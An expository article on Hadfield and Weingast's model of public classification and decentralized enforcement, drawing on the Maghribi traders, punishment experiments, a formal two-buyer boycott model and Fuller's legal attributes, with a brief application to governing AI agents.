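# Public classification of conduct and its enforcement by independent actors: from legal theory to AI agents

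## What a classification institution does

A classification institution is an identifiable body, or a settled social practice, that labels acts as punishable or not for a whole group of people. Examples include courts, village elders, merchants' guilds and religious authorities. Many such bodies have no police, prisons or power to seize property, so their verdicts matter only if ordinary members act on them, for instance by refusing to trade with an offender. This is called decentralized enforcement because ordinary parties each decide alone whether to impose sanctions, without an official order or a binding agreement. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and the political scientist Barry Weingast developed a formal model of public classification combined with decentralized enforcement in 2012. It has since entered the debate on how to govern AI agents, programs that carry out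 long tasks for a user with little supervision.

### A merchant under suspicion

In March 1055 Abūn ben Sadaqa, a merchant in Jerusalem, wrote an angry letter to Hayyim, a trader who had done business with him. Abūn belonged to the Maghribis, Jewish merchants from the western Muslim lands who traded all over the Muslim Mediterranean and relied on one another as agents. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) would ship goods to a colleague in Palermo to sell. Since the owner could not watch the sale, the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. People were saying that Abūn had taken a Maghribi elder's money. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, treats the letter as a record of collective punishment. Nobody jailed Abūn, but Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters, and Abūn complained that even after he had cleared his name, no one in those lands would go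 into business with him.

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) dispute nearly all of this. They print the letter in translation and point out how little it reveals about the alleged wrong. Some people in Jerusalem were talking about a Maghribi gentleman's money. Others said that Abūn owed money to the authorities, and the sum grew from 100 dinars to 1,000 as the story spread. They argue that the quarrel could as easily have concerned a debt or an inheritance, and that the worst accusations came up in a court of law. Greif replies that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered. On either reading, people with no part in the original quarrel had to decide whether to keep dealing with Abūn, and the charge against him varied with the speaker.

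### Classifying, sanctioning, complying

Abūn's case involves three jobs. Somebody has to classify the act by deciding whether what Abūn did with the money counts as a wrong. Somebody has to sanction it, usually at their own expense, since a merchant who drops a capable agent also loses the business that agent would have brought in. And people who later face the same temptation have to comply, which they have reason to do if they expect a sanction for doing what Abūn did. In a modern state, courts classify and officials sanction on the courts' orders, so classifying and sanctioning can look like one job.

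Among the Maghribi traders, classification and enforcement were separate at least some of the time. Around 1040 a merchant in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā al-Majjānī, of failing to hand over the proceeds of a sale. People who owed Yaḥyā money then held it back. He did not sue them. He wrote that he would do whatever a court imposed on him, and that his only wish was to be "cleared". In Greif's interpretation, Yaḥyā wanted a finding that would change what the other traders expected of one another, and the court's power to punish mattered little. Greif also says the courts made cheating public and helped define it. But the separation was never complete. Edwards and Ogilvie cite cases in which Jewish court officials threatened to hand debtors over to the Muslim authorities, and in which those authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay.

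Compliance is the hardest of these jobs to document, because the evidence for it is a wrong that did not happen. A possible example is Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo, who sold an associate's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain with the associate, though no law required it and he meant to scale back the relationship anyway. Greif attributes this to Khallūf's concern for his standing among other traders, while Greif's critics think Khallūf wanted to leave the partnership without a dispute.

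### Why outsiders punish, and why they need to agree

In third-party punishment, someone who was not harmed by the wrong sanctions the wrongdoer. It differs from retaliation, in which victims act on their own sense of injury. It need not involve force. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, give withdrawn cooperation and damage to reputation as typical forms. Stepping in puts the third party at risk of ending up in a fight or losing friends or a job.

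Some people will spend their own money to punish unfairness even when they have nothing to gain. In the standard experiment, one player divides a sum of money with a second player who has no say. An onlooker, whose own payoff does not depend on the division, may spend money to reduce what the divider keeps. In *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004), Fehr and Fischbacher found that almost two-thirds of onlookers punished unfair divisions, and that they punished more as the division grew more unequal. Yet Carpenter and Matthews observe in *Norm Enforcement* that the punishment was too weak to make unfairness unprofitable. That may be because there was only one onlooker. If so, the result suggests that deterrence usually requires several people to punish the same act.

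Getting several people to do so runs into what economists call the second-order free-rider problem. Everyone in a group benefits when someone punishes a cheat, but only the punisher bears the burden, so each member does best by leaving it to the others. *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions* (Molleman, Kölle and colleagues, 2019) measured how people respond to this problem in groups of three. Each member chose whether to contribute to a common benefit, and then two of them could each pay one unit to take three from the third. In the first study, 78.9 percent of the 1,336 potential punishers never punished, whatever the other one did. Those who did punish most often did so only if the other punisher did too. Across this study and a replication, 43 percent of those who punished followed this pattern, 32 percent punished regardless, and 25 percent punished only if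 the other did not. The last group seem happy to leave punishment to someone else, and all the punishers belonged to their target's group, so they were not pure outsiders. Still, a fair number of people who would not start a boycott appear willing to join one.

Paying people to punish can backfire. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports experiments in which cooperation fell when third parties earned money by punishing. The fall disappeared only when the experimenters changed the game so that third parties could punish unfair offers but no others. The reward reduced cooperation when nothing tied punishment to a prior classification of the offer.

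Uncertainty about whether a wrong has occurred weakens the willingness to punish too. Toribio-Flórez, Saße and Baumert (2022), in *Proof Under Reasonable Doubt*, ran two versions of the division game. In one, onlookers knew exactly how much the divider had started with. In the other they knew only the range, so a small gift could have been either mean or fair. In the first study, average punishment summed over five unequal divisions fell from 10.83 units to 6.11 under doubt, and punishment was lower under doubt in all six studies. In one study, onlookers could learn the true amount by accepting a lower chance of winning a voucher. About 36 percent did, and they punished more heavily than people who had known the amount from the start, but those who chose to find out probably cared more to begin with. The doubt in these studies concerned a fact, under a rule that most participants shared,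 whereas Abūn's contemporaries were unsure of the facts and perhaps of the rule as well.

Punishers achieve little if they disagree about what counts as cheating, even if each is certain. Suppose a seller has twenty customers, each of whom regards one late delivery in ten as cheating and leaves when it happens to anyone. If their judgments are unrelated, the seller loses two customers on average for each late delivery. A seller who saves more by delivering late than two customers are worth will keep doing it. If all twenty instead condemn the same tenth of late deliveries, the number of refusals is the same, but the seller loses every customer over those deliveries and none over the rest. If the customers' shared standard is public, the seller can also see in advance which late deliveries to avoid.

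### Common knowledge and equilibrium

Whether outsiders punish depends heavily on what they expect of each other. Such expectations can sustain an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Greif's account of the Maghribis shows how two different equilibria can exist among the same people. If every merchant expects the others to shun a known cheat, the cheat has little future business left to protect. That makes him more likely to cheat again, so each merchant avoids him out of self-interest, without needing to care about justice or to punish merchants who fail to punish. But if traders expect only the victim's close associates to react, the cheat still has a good reputation to lose elsewhere. He is then no riskier than any other agent, and an uninvolved merchant has no reason to turn him away.

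Information alone cannot move a group from the second state to the first, since each merchant might learn of the offence and still be unsure what the others have heard. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without limit. If twenty traders each receive a private letter about Abūn, they all know the charge, but a trader who drops him may be acting alone. If someone reads the letter aloud to all twenty in one room, each trader also sees the others listening.

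The Maghribis' letters often fell short of this. Edwards and Ogilvie stress how slowly news traveled and how often traders dismissed what they heard as slander. Two brothers in Algeria, for example, wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Khallūf, the pepper seller, told an associate that he would never have entered their partnership had he listened to what people said. Greif detects regret in the remark, but it also shows that Khallūf had heard the talk and discounted it. Rumor is a poor basis for joint action because traders can discount it in this way. A public verdict from a recognized source is harder to discount, and a trader who hears it can assume that the others will treat it the same way. Hadfield and Weingast use a model with two buyers and one seller to work out when that is enough to make a boycott worth joining.

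### A test for legal order

Hadfield and Weingast use these distinctions to define legal order. Under their definition, a legal order exists when an identifiable entity deliberately supplies a scheme that classifies some acts as wrongful, and people forgo wrongful acts to a significant extent because of that scheme. The definition does not specify who punishes wrongful acts, so it could be the state, neighbors, or both.

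Hadfield and Weingast drew the line there for a practical reason. They reviewed the social science on the rule of law and found that most writers either equate law with a government that holds a monopoly on legitimate force or treat it as indistinguishable from culture. On either view, there is little useful advice to give a country without working courts, only that it should already be well governed or should respect the law more.

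A statute that everyone ignores fails the second part of the test. A custom of queueing fails the first part, however faithfully people observe it, because no entity issued it. The rumors about Abūn also fail the first part. Yaḥyā's court was an identifiable source of verdicts, so it would pass if traders adjusted their conduct to its findings. It is doubtful that they did in his case, because his name later appears on a list of people receiving communal charity. The causal clause is the hardest to satisfy. A guild that condemns lateness adds nothing if sellers would have delivered on time anyway, and historical records seldom allow a clean comparison of conduct with and without the guild's judgment. The test also sets no threshold for "to a significant extent." It is only a minimum: a tyrant's decrees could satisfy it, but Hadfield and Weingast do not want to call most such regimes legal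 orders, which is one reason they ask what further properties a classifier needs.

The requirement of a deliberate source follows a distinction that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Primary rules, such as "deliver the goods" or "do not steal", govern conduct directly. Secondary rules determine which primary rules are valid, who may change them and who decides disputed cases. A community with only primary rules can be orderly, but it adapts slowly. For example, if some manufacturers stop keeping large stocks, a five-day delay that was once harmless now halts production. Where norms emerge only from practice, it may take years of quarrels before such a delay counts as a wrong. A guild with recognized authority over such questions can announce a four-day limit that takes effect the next month.

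Thinkers in an older tradition distrust this emphasis on deliberate rule-making. One of them, the economist Friedrich Hayek, held that rules of just conduct can evolve without anyone having designed them. A 2016 discussion on Econlib, an economics website, welcomed Hadfield and Weingast's stress on private enforcement but objected that they had miscast Hayek as believing that law came from government. The two views are closer than they look. English common-law judges traditionally claimed to find the law rather than make it, yet they were an identifiable body whose rulings clarified and altered what people could expect. The test requires someone to state the classification deliberately, but not to have invented it.

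The question now arises for AI agents because they are taking over some of the buying, hiring and contracting in which people can refuse to deal with one another. A purchasing manager who learns that a supplier ignores court judgments may drop it, and the prospect of many such refusals helps keep suppliers honest. A company that has a program choose among thousands of suppliers by price, quality and delivery time may unintentionally remove those refusals. The program also deals mostly with strangers, and faster than gossip or a court can keep up with, so it has less chance to absorb local opinion than a merchant in Fustat had. Training it on a fixed list of norms works until the norms change or a case comes up that the list does not cover. This is why there is interest in public bodies that such agents could consult before they act.

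## The model of two buyers and a seller

A public verdict lets people agree that a seller has cheated someone, but it does not give an unharmed customer a reason to pass up a good purchase. In Hadfield and Weingast's 2012 model, any such reason must come from self-interest, because the two buyers and one seller care only about their own profits. No court can compel them, and the only outside body classifies the seller's deliveries.

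### What each party stands to gain

Buyers A and B each buy one item per period from the same seller, indefinitely. An item is worth V to a buyer, who pays the price P in advance. Proper delivery costs the seller c. Occasionally the seller can save that cost, for instance by using a cheaper carrier or a different raw material. Some of these savings harm nobody, but others leave the buyer with an item that, in the buyer's own judgment, falls short of the contract. The model treats such a delivery as worthless to the buyer.

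| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | value of a proper delivery to the buyer | 100 |
| P | price, paid in advance | 60 |
| c | what the seller saves by cheating | 30 |
| θ | chance per period that the seller can save c by wronging a given buyer | 0.2 |
| δ | discount factor: what one unit of money next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| r | convergence: how often the public classifier condemns what the buyer privately judges a wrong | varies |
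| ρ | chance that the other buyer will not join a boycott | varies |

If the seller takes every chance to cheat, a buyer still earns (1−θ)V − P per period on average, which is 20 in the example. Both buyers would therefore keep buying even if nothing restrained the seller. Hadfield and Weingast chose this assumption deliberately, so that a buyer who stays away gives up a gain. Cheating does not make this seller a worse risk in future, as it does for the known cheat in Greif's account of the Maghribis. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other. In *What is Law?*, an earlier draft of the model, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) suggest that the seller could also be a landlord and the buyers serfs, who work the land first and risk losing too much of the harvest later.

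The only penalty available is to buy nothing for one period. If one buyer does this, the seller loses next period's profit on that sale, worth δ(P−c) today. In the example that is 0.9 × 30 = 27, less than the 30 that cheating saves, so a lone boycott does not deter. If both buyers stay away the seller loses 54, and cheating no longer pays. In general, a boycott deters only when both buyers join if

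δP/(1+δ) < c < 2δP/(1+2δ).

With these numbers, c has to lie between about 28.4 and 38.6. Below that range a single buyer can deter the seller alone, and above it even both together cannot. The range also assumes a one-period boycott. A lone buyer who stayed away for two periods would cost the seller about 51, enough to deter. Hadfield and Weingast favor the joint boycott because two buyers acting at once do more damage than one buyer acting twice, and because their threat protects both of them.

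### Why private judgment cannot trigger the boycott

The obvious plan is for both buyers to boycott whenever either feels wronged. If the seller expected this, it would never cheat, so the buyers would never have to boycott. This is an equilibrium, but it depends on a threat the buyers would not carry out.

If the seller cheats A anyway, A's money is gone, and a boycott would cost each buyer another 20. Once the boycott ended, the seller would face the same temptations as before. Both buyers therefore do better to go on buying, and a seller who can work this out will cheat. Game theorists exclude equilibria that rest on threats like this one by requiring subgame perfection, which means that every threat must still be worth carrying out when the occasion arises.

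The usual solution is to punish buyers who fail to punish, then to punish those who fail to punish them, and so on. Weingast had used a version of this in an earlier model of medieval trade fairs. Hadfield and Weingast reject it in the 2011 draft because they see no reason, apart from the equilibrium itself, for anyone to behave that way. Buyers who have no shared standard of cheating also cannot agree on when a punishment was due.

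The plan would fail without a shared standard, even if the threat were credible. Each buyer judges deliveries by what Hadfield and Weingast call an idiosyncratic logic, a private way of reasoning that others cannot reconstruct with reasonable effort. Suppose A insists on punctual delivery. The seller's other customers accept anything within a few days, so the seller may not take A literally. When the goods arrive two days late, B cannot tell whether the seller has broken a promise to A. A could announce that it had, but too late to guide the seller, who had to choose a carrier without knowing which choices A would denounce. Most models of reputation avoid this problem by assuming that everyone recognizes the same acts as cheating.

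### The common logic

In Hadfield and Weingast's solution, a third party supplies a common logic, R, for classifying deliveries to either buyer. Their examples include village customs as the elders state them, rabbinical teachings and the Archbishop of Hamburg. R includes both the rules and the procedures for reaching a verdict, and nobody can see all of it in advance. The parties can see a public record, such as past decisions or an incomplete set of rules, from which they all make the same prediction about a new case. This prediction is common knowledge, though it may be wrong.

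Each period then runs as follows:

1. Each buyer decides whether to buy, and pays.
2. The seller learns whether there is a corner to cut, checks how R would probably classify it, and delivers.
3. Both buyers observe the deliveries.
4. A buyer who feels wronged says so publicly.
5. The institution announces whether the delivery was wrongful under R.

If the institution rules that the seller acted wrongfully, the buyers decide separately at the start of the next period whether to boycott. The institution rules only when a buyer complains, and buyers have no motive to invent complaints because a successful one brings no damages. When the system works, the seller avoids everything it expects R to condemn. Except where the seller predicted wrongly, the remaining complaints concern wrongs that R does not recognize, so the institution rejects them. A researcher who counted only convictions would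 therefore miss the institution's deterrent effect.

### When a buyer will join

R will not match either buyer's private judgment exactly, and the convergence r measures how closely it matches a particular buyer's. If r is 0.5, R condemns half of the acts that buyer considers wrong, and deterrence can prevent only that half.

Suppose for now that by boycotting once, a buyer can secure a future in which the seller avoids everything that R condemns. The boycott costs the buyer one period's ordinary profit, (1−θ)V − P. In return, the buyer avoids a loss of V in a fraction rθ of all later periods. That gain of rθV per period, starting next period and lasting forever, is worth rθV × δ/(1−δ) today. Boycotting pays if the gain is at least as large as the cost, which rearranges to

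r ≥ ((1−δ)/δ) · [(1−θ)V − P]/(θV).

In the example, the boycott costs the buyer 20 and the gain is worth 180r, so the buyer joins if r is at least 0.11. A classifier could miss eight of every nine wrongs and still be worth supporting. The threshold is this low because the buyer bears the cost once but benefits in every later period. If the buyer expected the arrangement to last only five more periods, r would have to be at least 0.27. Impatience also raises the threshold. At δ = 0.6, a joint boycott still costs the seller 36, which is enough to deter, but each buyer now needs an r of at least 0.67.

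Buyers whom the seller can cheat more often will accept a worse classifier, because they have more to gain from joining and less ordinary profit to give up. With the other numbers unchanged, a buyer whom the seller can cheat in fewer than one period in 25 will not join even if R agrees with that buyer's judgment every time. A classification institution may therefore have trouble recruiting a market's best-served customers, whose refusal to buy could hurt a seller most.

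A buyer also has to consider whether the other one will join. If the chance that the other will not is ρ, the boycott produces lasting deterrence only with probability 1−ρ, and the threshold becomes

r ≥ [1/(1−ρ)] · ((1−δ)/δ) · [(1−θ)V − P]/(θV).

At ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the threshold doubles to 0.22, which is still modest, but the arrangement fails because the seller is no longer deterred. If each buyer boycotts with probability one half, the seller's expected loss falls from 54 to 27, which is less than the 30 gained by cheating. On this calculation, the seller is deterred only if each buyer's chance of not boycotting is below about 44 percent.

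That figure is probably too generous. In the draft's proof, Hadfield and Weingast compare the seller's profits over only two periods, reasoning that the seller behaves properly in all the others. But under the strategies they propose, a buyer who fails to boycott ends deterrence for good, and the seller can then cheat freely. If R condemns half of the wrongs, the seller saves another 6 per period on average by cheating freely, which is worth about 49 when the seller first decides whether to cheat. With this gain included, the seller holds back only while each buyer's chance of not joining the boycott is below roughly 17 percent. A seller who suspects that the buyers' support for R is weak therefore has good reason to test it by cheating.

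### Why punish a wrong done to someone else

This does not yet explain why B should boycott the seller for cheating A, since B has lost nothing and would lose 20 by boycotting. Hadfield and Weingast answer that B's decision depends on what A and the seller would conclude if B kept buying.

Only B knows how well R serves B, and that can change. In the 2011 draft it changes because B's needs change, and in the 2012 version because new rulings alter B's estimate of how R will treat future cases. In both versions, the others can judge how well R serves B only by what B does. In the equilibrium, a buyer boycotts exactly when R remains worth supporting, so a failure to boycott means that R no longer serves that buyer well enough. If B fails to boycott, A expects no help from B in future and stops boycotting, since a lone boycott achieves nothing. The seller sees this and resumes cheating both buyers.

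B therefore boycotts to protect B's own future, not out of anger at the seller or the taste for fairness that onlookers showed in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment. If r is 0.5, deterrence gives B an extra 10 per period, worth 90 today, while B loses 20 by boycotting. B has this motive only because the buyers' judgments are private, which is also what ruled out the obvious plan. If A were certain that R would always suit B, A would learn nothing new from a missed boycott, and B could skip it safely. The model needs some doubt about each buyer's support, but not so much that the seller risks a boycott.

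The motive also depends on the parties' initial beliefs. If everyone saw a missed boycott as an oversight, missing one would carry no penalty. If nobody expected boycotts at all, each buyer would be right not to start one. Hadfield and Weingast call this second state disorder, and point out that it may be better for a buyer whose complaints R seldom upholds. They therefore do not regard the problem as pure coordination, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where any agreement is better than none.

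### The result and the assumptions behind it

Hadfield and Weingast's main proposition is that the following behavior is an equilibrium if r is above the threshold for both buyers and c is below what the seller expects to lose from boycotts. Each buyer boycotts for one period after any delivery that is wrongful under R, unless the other buyer has previously failed to do so. The seller avoids such deliveries unless a buyer has failed to boycott. Everyone believes that each buyer supports R with probability 1−ρ, and lowers that probability to zero after a missed boycott. This is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which means that each party's plan is the best available given its beliefs, even in situations that should never arise, and that the beliefs fit the plans.

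The model shows that public classification can restrain a seller without official enforcement, but not that it usually will. TOTM's *What is Law?*, a short summary of the paper, describes the model as an existence proof that is not meant to make empirical predictions. The result depends heavily on several of the model's assumptions.

One assumption is that the seller never gets the chance to cheat both buyers in the same period. In the example, cheating both would save the seller 60, while the joint boycott would cost only 54. The same problem arises with other numbers, because cheating twice doubles the saving and a second boycotter doubles the loss. Whenever a boycott by one buyer is too weak to deter one wrong, a boycott by both is too weak to deter two. The threat therefore works against a seller who cheats one customer at a time, but not against one who ships a bad batch to everybody.

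The price is also fixed, so the seller cannot pay a buyer to break a boycott. If r is 0.5, B would need at least 70 to abandon the boycott after the seller cheats A. B's purchase would be worth 84 to the seller, with 30 in profit now and 54 from being free to cheat later. A secret payment of 75 would leave B and the seller better off at A's expense. In real markets, rebates and special terms make such deals possible.

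Both buyers also see every delivery, and consulting R costs nothing. The Maghribis, by contrast, relied on year-old letters and disputed rumors. Doubt about R's verdicts would be especially damaging. If a buyer stayed out of a boycott, the others could no longer infer a loss of support, because that buyer might have read R differently. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the system can tolerate much less uncertainty than an individual buyer could, since each party must be confident that the others are making the same prediction. The demands for clarity, stability and neutrality follow from this. The model also leaves out competing classifiers, so the buyers choose only between R and disorder.

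The model also does not explain how R comes to be accepted. The 2011 draft partly addresses this with a sequence in which the seller has wronged somebody, A boycotts alone and names R as the reason, and B decides in the next period whether to join. A gives up two periods' profit and B only one, so A needs a classifier closer to its own views than B does. With δ = 0.9, A's threshold for r is 0.23 if B is certain to follow and 0.47 if B is as likely as not to follow, while B's threshold is 0.11. With δ = 0.6, A's threshold is 1.78, and since r cannot exceed 1, neither buyer would start a boycott. B's threshold for joining is 0.67, so the same two buyers could maintain an existing order that neither would start. Hadfield and Weingast dropped this sequence from the published version, which describes an order already in place.

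*The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order*, a 2017 review of two books on why people comply with law, raises a broader objection. It accepts that game theory can reconcile obedience with self-interest, but argues that the theory cannot predict how large a cooperative group will be or what form its institutions will take. The objection also applies to this model, because the formula gives the convergence a buyer needs but does not predict which classifier will provide it, such as a guild or an archbishop.

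### Whether one missed boycott ends everything

The belief that a single missed boycott will end deterrence is reasonable with two buyers, because the boycott needs both of them and each can see what the other does. The belief is harder to justify with many buyers, whether or not the boycott needs all of them.

Suppose a market has twenty buyers on the same terms. Any two of them could inflict the loss of 54 that deters the seller from cheating one customer. The other eighteen could keep buying, and each buyer would prefer to be one of them. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge this free-rider problem and leave it unsolved. They argue that a free rider would still lose something, because a missed boycott lowers the others' confidence in R. They conjecture that deterrence survives where the group able to punish any one wrong is small enough for each absence to be noticed.

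Now suppose everyone must join, and a single absence makes the arrangement fail. In theory, this could work at any size. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) describes a group in which each member can cooperate or defect, and everyone learns only whether anybody defected. If nobody makes a mistake, a single defection is always detected, so every member has the same reason to cooperate in a group of a thousand as in a group of two.

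Small mistakes destroy this in large groups. Suppose each member accidentally misses a boycott 1 percent of the time. In a pair, a buyer's own participation decides the outcome 99 percent of the time, since the other will almost certainly take part. With a hundred members, the chance that none of the others slips is 37 percent. With a thousand it is about 1 in 23,000, so someone else will almost certainly break the boycott whatever any one member does, and no member has much reason to make the sacrifice. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove more generally that if a group relies on rewards and penalties that fall on all its members together, the patience its members need grows exponentially with the group's size. In practice, the threat of collective collapse therefore can't hold a large group together.

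Sugaya and Wolitzky begin with a passage from David Hume that closely fits the two-buyer model. Hume wrote that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will be abandoned if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand people cannot, because each will try to leave the work to the rest. Yet large groups do cooperate, and Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Quebec federation of maple syrup producers, which has more than 7,000 members. The federation monitors their sales, and those who break its rules risk fines, impounded syrup and eventually the loss of their farms. Each member fears being penalized individually and need not worry that one violation will bring down the cartel. The government backs the federation, so its enforcement is not decentralized, but the example still shows the kind of incentive that a large group needs.

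Some people will also habitually refuse to take part. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, study large groups in which any member may be someone who never cooperates. They find that cooperation survives only if the group can make defectors worse off than the average member. Otherwise, ordinary members do better by imitating the defectors. A buyer who ignores a boycott earns 20 while the boycotters earn nothing, and the collapse that follows hurts everyone equally. The theorem does not exactly cover Hadfield and Weingast's case, because in their equilibrium the threat of a boycott deters cheating and no boycott takes place. It becomes relevant once sellers sometimes cheat anyway and buyers have to boycott them.

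A large group therefore probably needs penalties aimed at the particular buyers who break a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast set aside such punishment of non-punishers, but one of their objections no longer applies once R exists, because the buyers then have a shared standard. The institution could also classify dealing with a condemned seller as a wrong in its own right. Someone would still have to find out who had kept buying, and a larger group needs more of this information. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits of individual members can support cooperation if the number of audits rises somewhat faster than the membership or the members are patient enough to make up the difference.

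## The properties the classifier must have

The two buyers would not both remain willing to boycott if the standard changed every week or protected only one of them. Hadfield and Weingast use this kind of reasoning to derive the features that the institution behind R must have. They call these features legal attributes because legal philosophers had already listed most of them for other reasons.

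The best-known list comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whose *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells of a king named Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex decides every case ad hoc, without ever making a rule. He keeps his rules secret, applies them to past acts, words them obscurely, lets them contradict one another, demands the impossible, changes them too often for anyone to plan, and ignores them when he decides cases. Fuller's eight features of law are the opposites of these failures: generality, promulgation, prospectivity, clarity, non-contradiction, possibility, stability, and congruence between announced rules and actual decisions.

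Fuller asked what features rules must have for people to follow them, and he thought governing by such rules showed respect for people as responsible agents. Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, agreed that law needs these features to some minimal degree but dismissed the moral claim. Hadfield and Weingast set the moral question aside and ask which features would keep self-interested buyers willing to boycott.

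| Attribute | On Fuller's list? | What it does in the model | How well the model supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | yes | lets the parties predict verdicts on new cases | assumed |
| Stability | yes | makes a boycott today pay off later | argued informally |
| Prospectivity and congruence | yes | tell the seller what to avoid | assumed |
| Universality | no | gives every buyer whose help is needed a reason to join | follows from the threshold for r |
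| Clarity and non-contradiction | yes | lead everyone to the same verdict | assumed; shown to be sufficient |
| Uniqueness, under one steward | no | gives a missed boycott one meaning | assumed; shown to be sufficient |
| Neutral, impersonal reasoning | no | makes verdicts cheaper to predict | conjectured |
| Public reasoning and open process | publication only | bring private circumstances into R | conjectured |

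Fuller's remaining feature, possibility, has no counterpart because the seller in the model can always deliver properly by paying c.

The 2012 proposition shows that boycotts can deter a seller when R has certain properties. It does not show that the properties are necessary, and Hadfield and Weingast wrote at the time that they had shown clarity and uniqueness only to be sufficient. Two years later, they wrote that legal order is possible only if the institution has the attributes, which fits the proof less well.

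### Predicting future verdicts

A buyer who gives up 20 today needs some idea of what R will condemn later, in circumstances that perhaps only that buyer can foresee. Nobody can list all of these circumstances in advance, so the public record has to be general enough to reason from. Decided cases can make this possible without general rules. English common law consisted largely of such cases, and a lawyer who studied the reasons for them could often predict the next decision. A bare list of verdicts would be much less useful, because a buyer who knows only that one late shipment of pepper was wrongful and another was not can infer little about late cloth.

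The seller needs prospectivity and congruence, because it chooses a carrier before anyone has complained. If a guild announces a four-day limit on lateness but then judges by how much the buyer lost, the seller cannot tell which deliveries will provoke a boycott. The buyers cannot tell either, so their estimates of r become unreliable.

The case for stability is that a boycott costs something now and pays off later. Suppose that in each period there is a chance q that R changes so much that it no longer protects a particular buyer at all. In the running example, deterrence was worth 180r to a buyer when R was permanent. Now it is worth

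20r · δ(1−q) / (1 − δ(1−q)).

If q is 10 percent, that comes to about 85r, and the minimum r at which a buyer will join rises from 0.11 to 0.23. If q is above about 44 percent, no buyer will join, even if R currently agrees with that buyer every time.

This calculation goes beyond the 2012 model, in which buyers learn more about R over time but never expect R itself to change. The calculation also assumes that change always hurts the buyer. If each new version of R served the buyer as well as the last, and the seller heard about it before delivering, frequent changes would do little damage. The argument is therefore a stronger case for predictable protection than for old rules.

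### Whose interests the classifier must cover

Hadfield and Weingast call a logic universal if it addresses everyone's rights and obligations in some way, which does not require equal treatment. If R recognized only wrongs against A, B's r would be zero and B would keep buying. This follows directly from the threshold, so universality has the firmest support of all the attributes.

The threshold still allows a lot of favoritism. If R condemned nine-tenths of the wrongs against A and only a fifth of those against B, both buyers would be above 0.11. Hadfield and Weingast only conjecture that there will be some equal treatment, because an institution that cannot observe either buyer's private logic is more likely to attract both if it writes rules for abstract buyers. Both buyers would also condemn some acts anyway, such as a complete failure to deliver.

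This argument gives no reason to protect people whose help is not needed. In Hadfield and Weingast's example, a third buyer, C, joins the market. A and B belong to an elite, C is a peasant, and a boycott by A and B is enough to deter the seller. R can then ignore wrongs against C. A and B have a reason to prefer this, because each would lose 20 by boycotting on C's behalf if the seller ever wronged C by mistake. Hadfield and Weingast wrote in 2014 that universality requires eliminating systems of privilege, but a footnote restricts universality to people who are essential to enforcement.

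C may gain protection if A and B need its help to deter cheating. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a market in which the seller can sell to only two of the three buyers next period, with each pair equally likely. If C never boycotts, a seller who cheats A loses 54 when A and B are next period's customers and 27 otherwise, for an average of 36. This is more than the 30 saved by cheating, so with these numbers A and B can deter cheating without C. If cheating saved 35, the average loss would be only 30, and they would need C's help.

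A legal order can therefore meet the model's conditions and still be oppressive. *Blogging the ARPS*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians reviewing the 2014 article, makes a related objection. It praises the article as an account of legal order but argues that it does not explain the rule of law, which also requires that nobody exercise power outside the legal process. On this view, England lacked the rule of law while the Star Chamber operated, even though its common-law courts were functioning. The review also says that corruption among officials deserves more weight, though Hadfield and Weingast would probably reply, it adds, that their attributes already exclude it.

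Hadfield and Weingast partly answer this objection in the 2014 article by deliberately separating the analysis of law from the problem of controlling government, which they leave for other work. The objection therefore concerns the scope of their theory and does not undermine their derivation of the attributes. It still matters in practice, because a merchant who can hire thugs need not care how fair the guild's court is.

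### One meaning for a missed boycott

The proposition assumes that everyone predicts the same verdict from R. The rules can be complicated, and even ambiguous, as long as a recognized process settles on one answer. An authoritative steward, the single body that resolves doubtful cases, does this. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that this is why established legal systems in complex societies usually have one supreme court. Fuller's features do not require such a steward. Two guild courts could each publish clear, consistent and stable rules, and buyers who followed different courts would still boycott at different times.

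The effect of ambiguity in R depends on who misreads it. If the seller misreads R and wrongs a buyer, both buyers still boycott as planned and the arrangement survives. Such mistakes make R less useful, but a buyer can allow for that. For example, if R condemns half of what a buyer considers wrong and the seller misreads a fifth of those cases, the threat of a boycott deters 40 percent of the wrongs instead of 50 percent.

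Disagreement between the buyers is more dangerous, because it makes a missed boycott weaker evidence that a buyer has stopped supporting R. Suppose A is 90 percent confident that B still supports R, and a supporter misreads one case in twenty. If B misses a boycott, A's confidence should fall to 31 percent. If supporters misread one case in five, it should fall only to 64 percent. A would then have good reason to forgive B. But if B expects to be forgiven, B has less to lose by skipping a boycott and so less reason to join.

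The model avoids this difficulty by giving both buyers a definite ruling before they decide whether to boycott. Hadfield and Weingast think a legal order could survive some ambiguity if the buyers waited for several missed boycotts before losing confidence in each other, but they have not proved it, and every extra boycott would be expensive. They suspect the limits on ambiguity are sharp. Their evidence, from the case studies in *Law without the State* (2013), is that many communities have worked hard to establish a single arbiter. That fits the theory, but communities may want a final arbiter for other reasons, such as ending feuds.

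### The case against an oracle

Suppose a sage in the marketplace answers every question about a delivery consistently, but nobody can reconstruct the sage's reasoning. Hadfield and Weingast accept that this might be enough for two buyers and a seller, who could ask before acting, but they give three practical reasons why it would work badly in a real market. Queries are likely to be costly. A buyer who asks about a possible future delivery has to disclose plans it would rather keep private until there is a dispute. A large market would eventually have more questions than one sage could answer.

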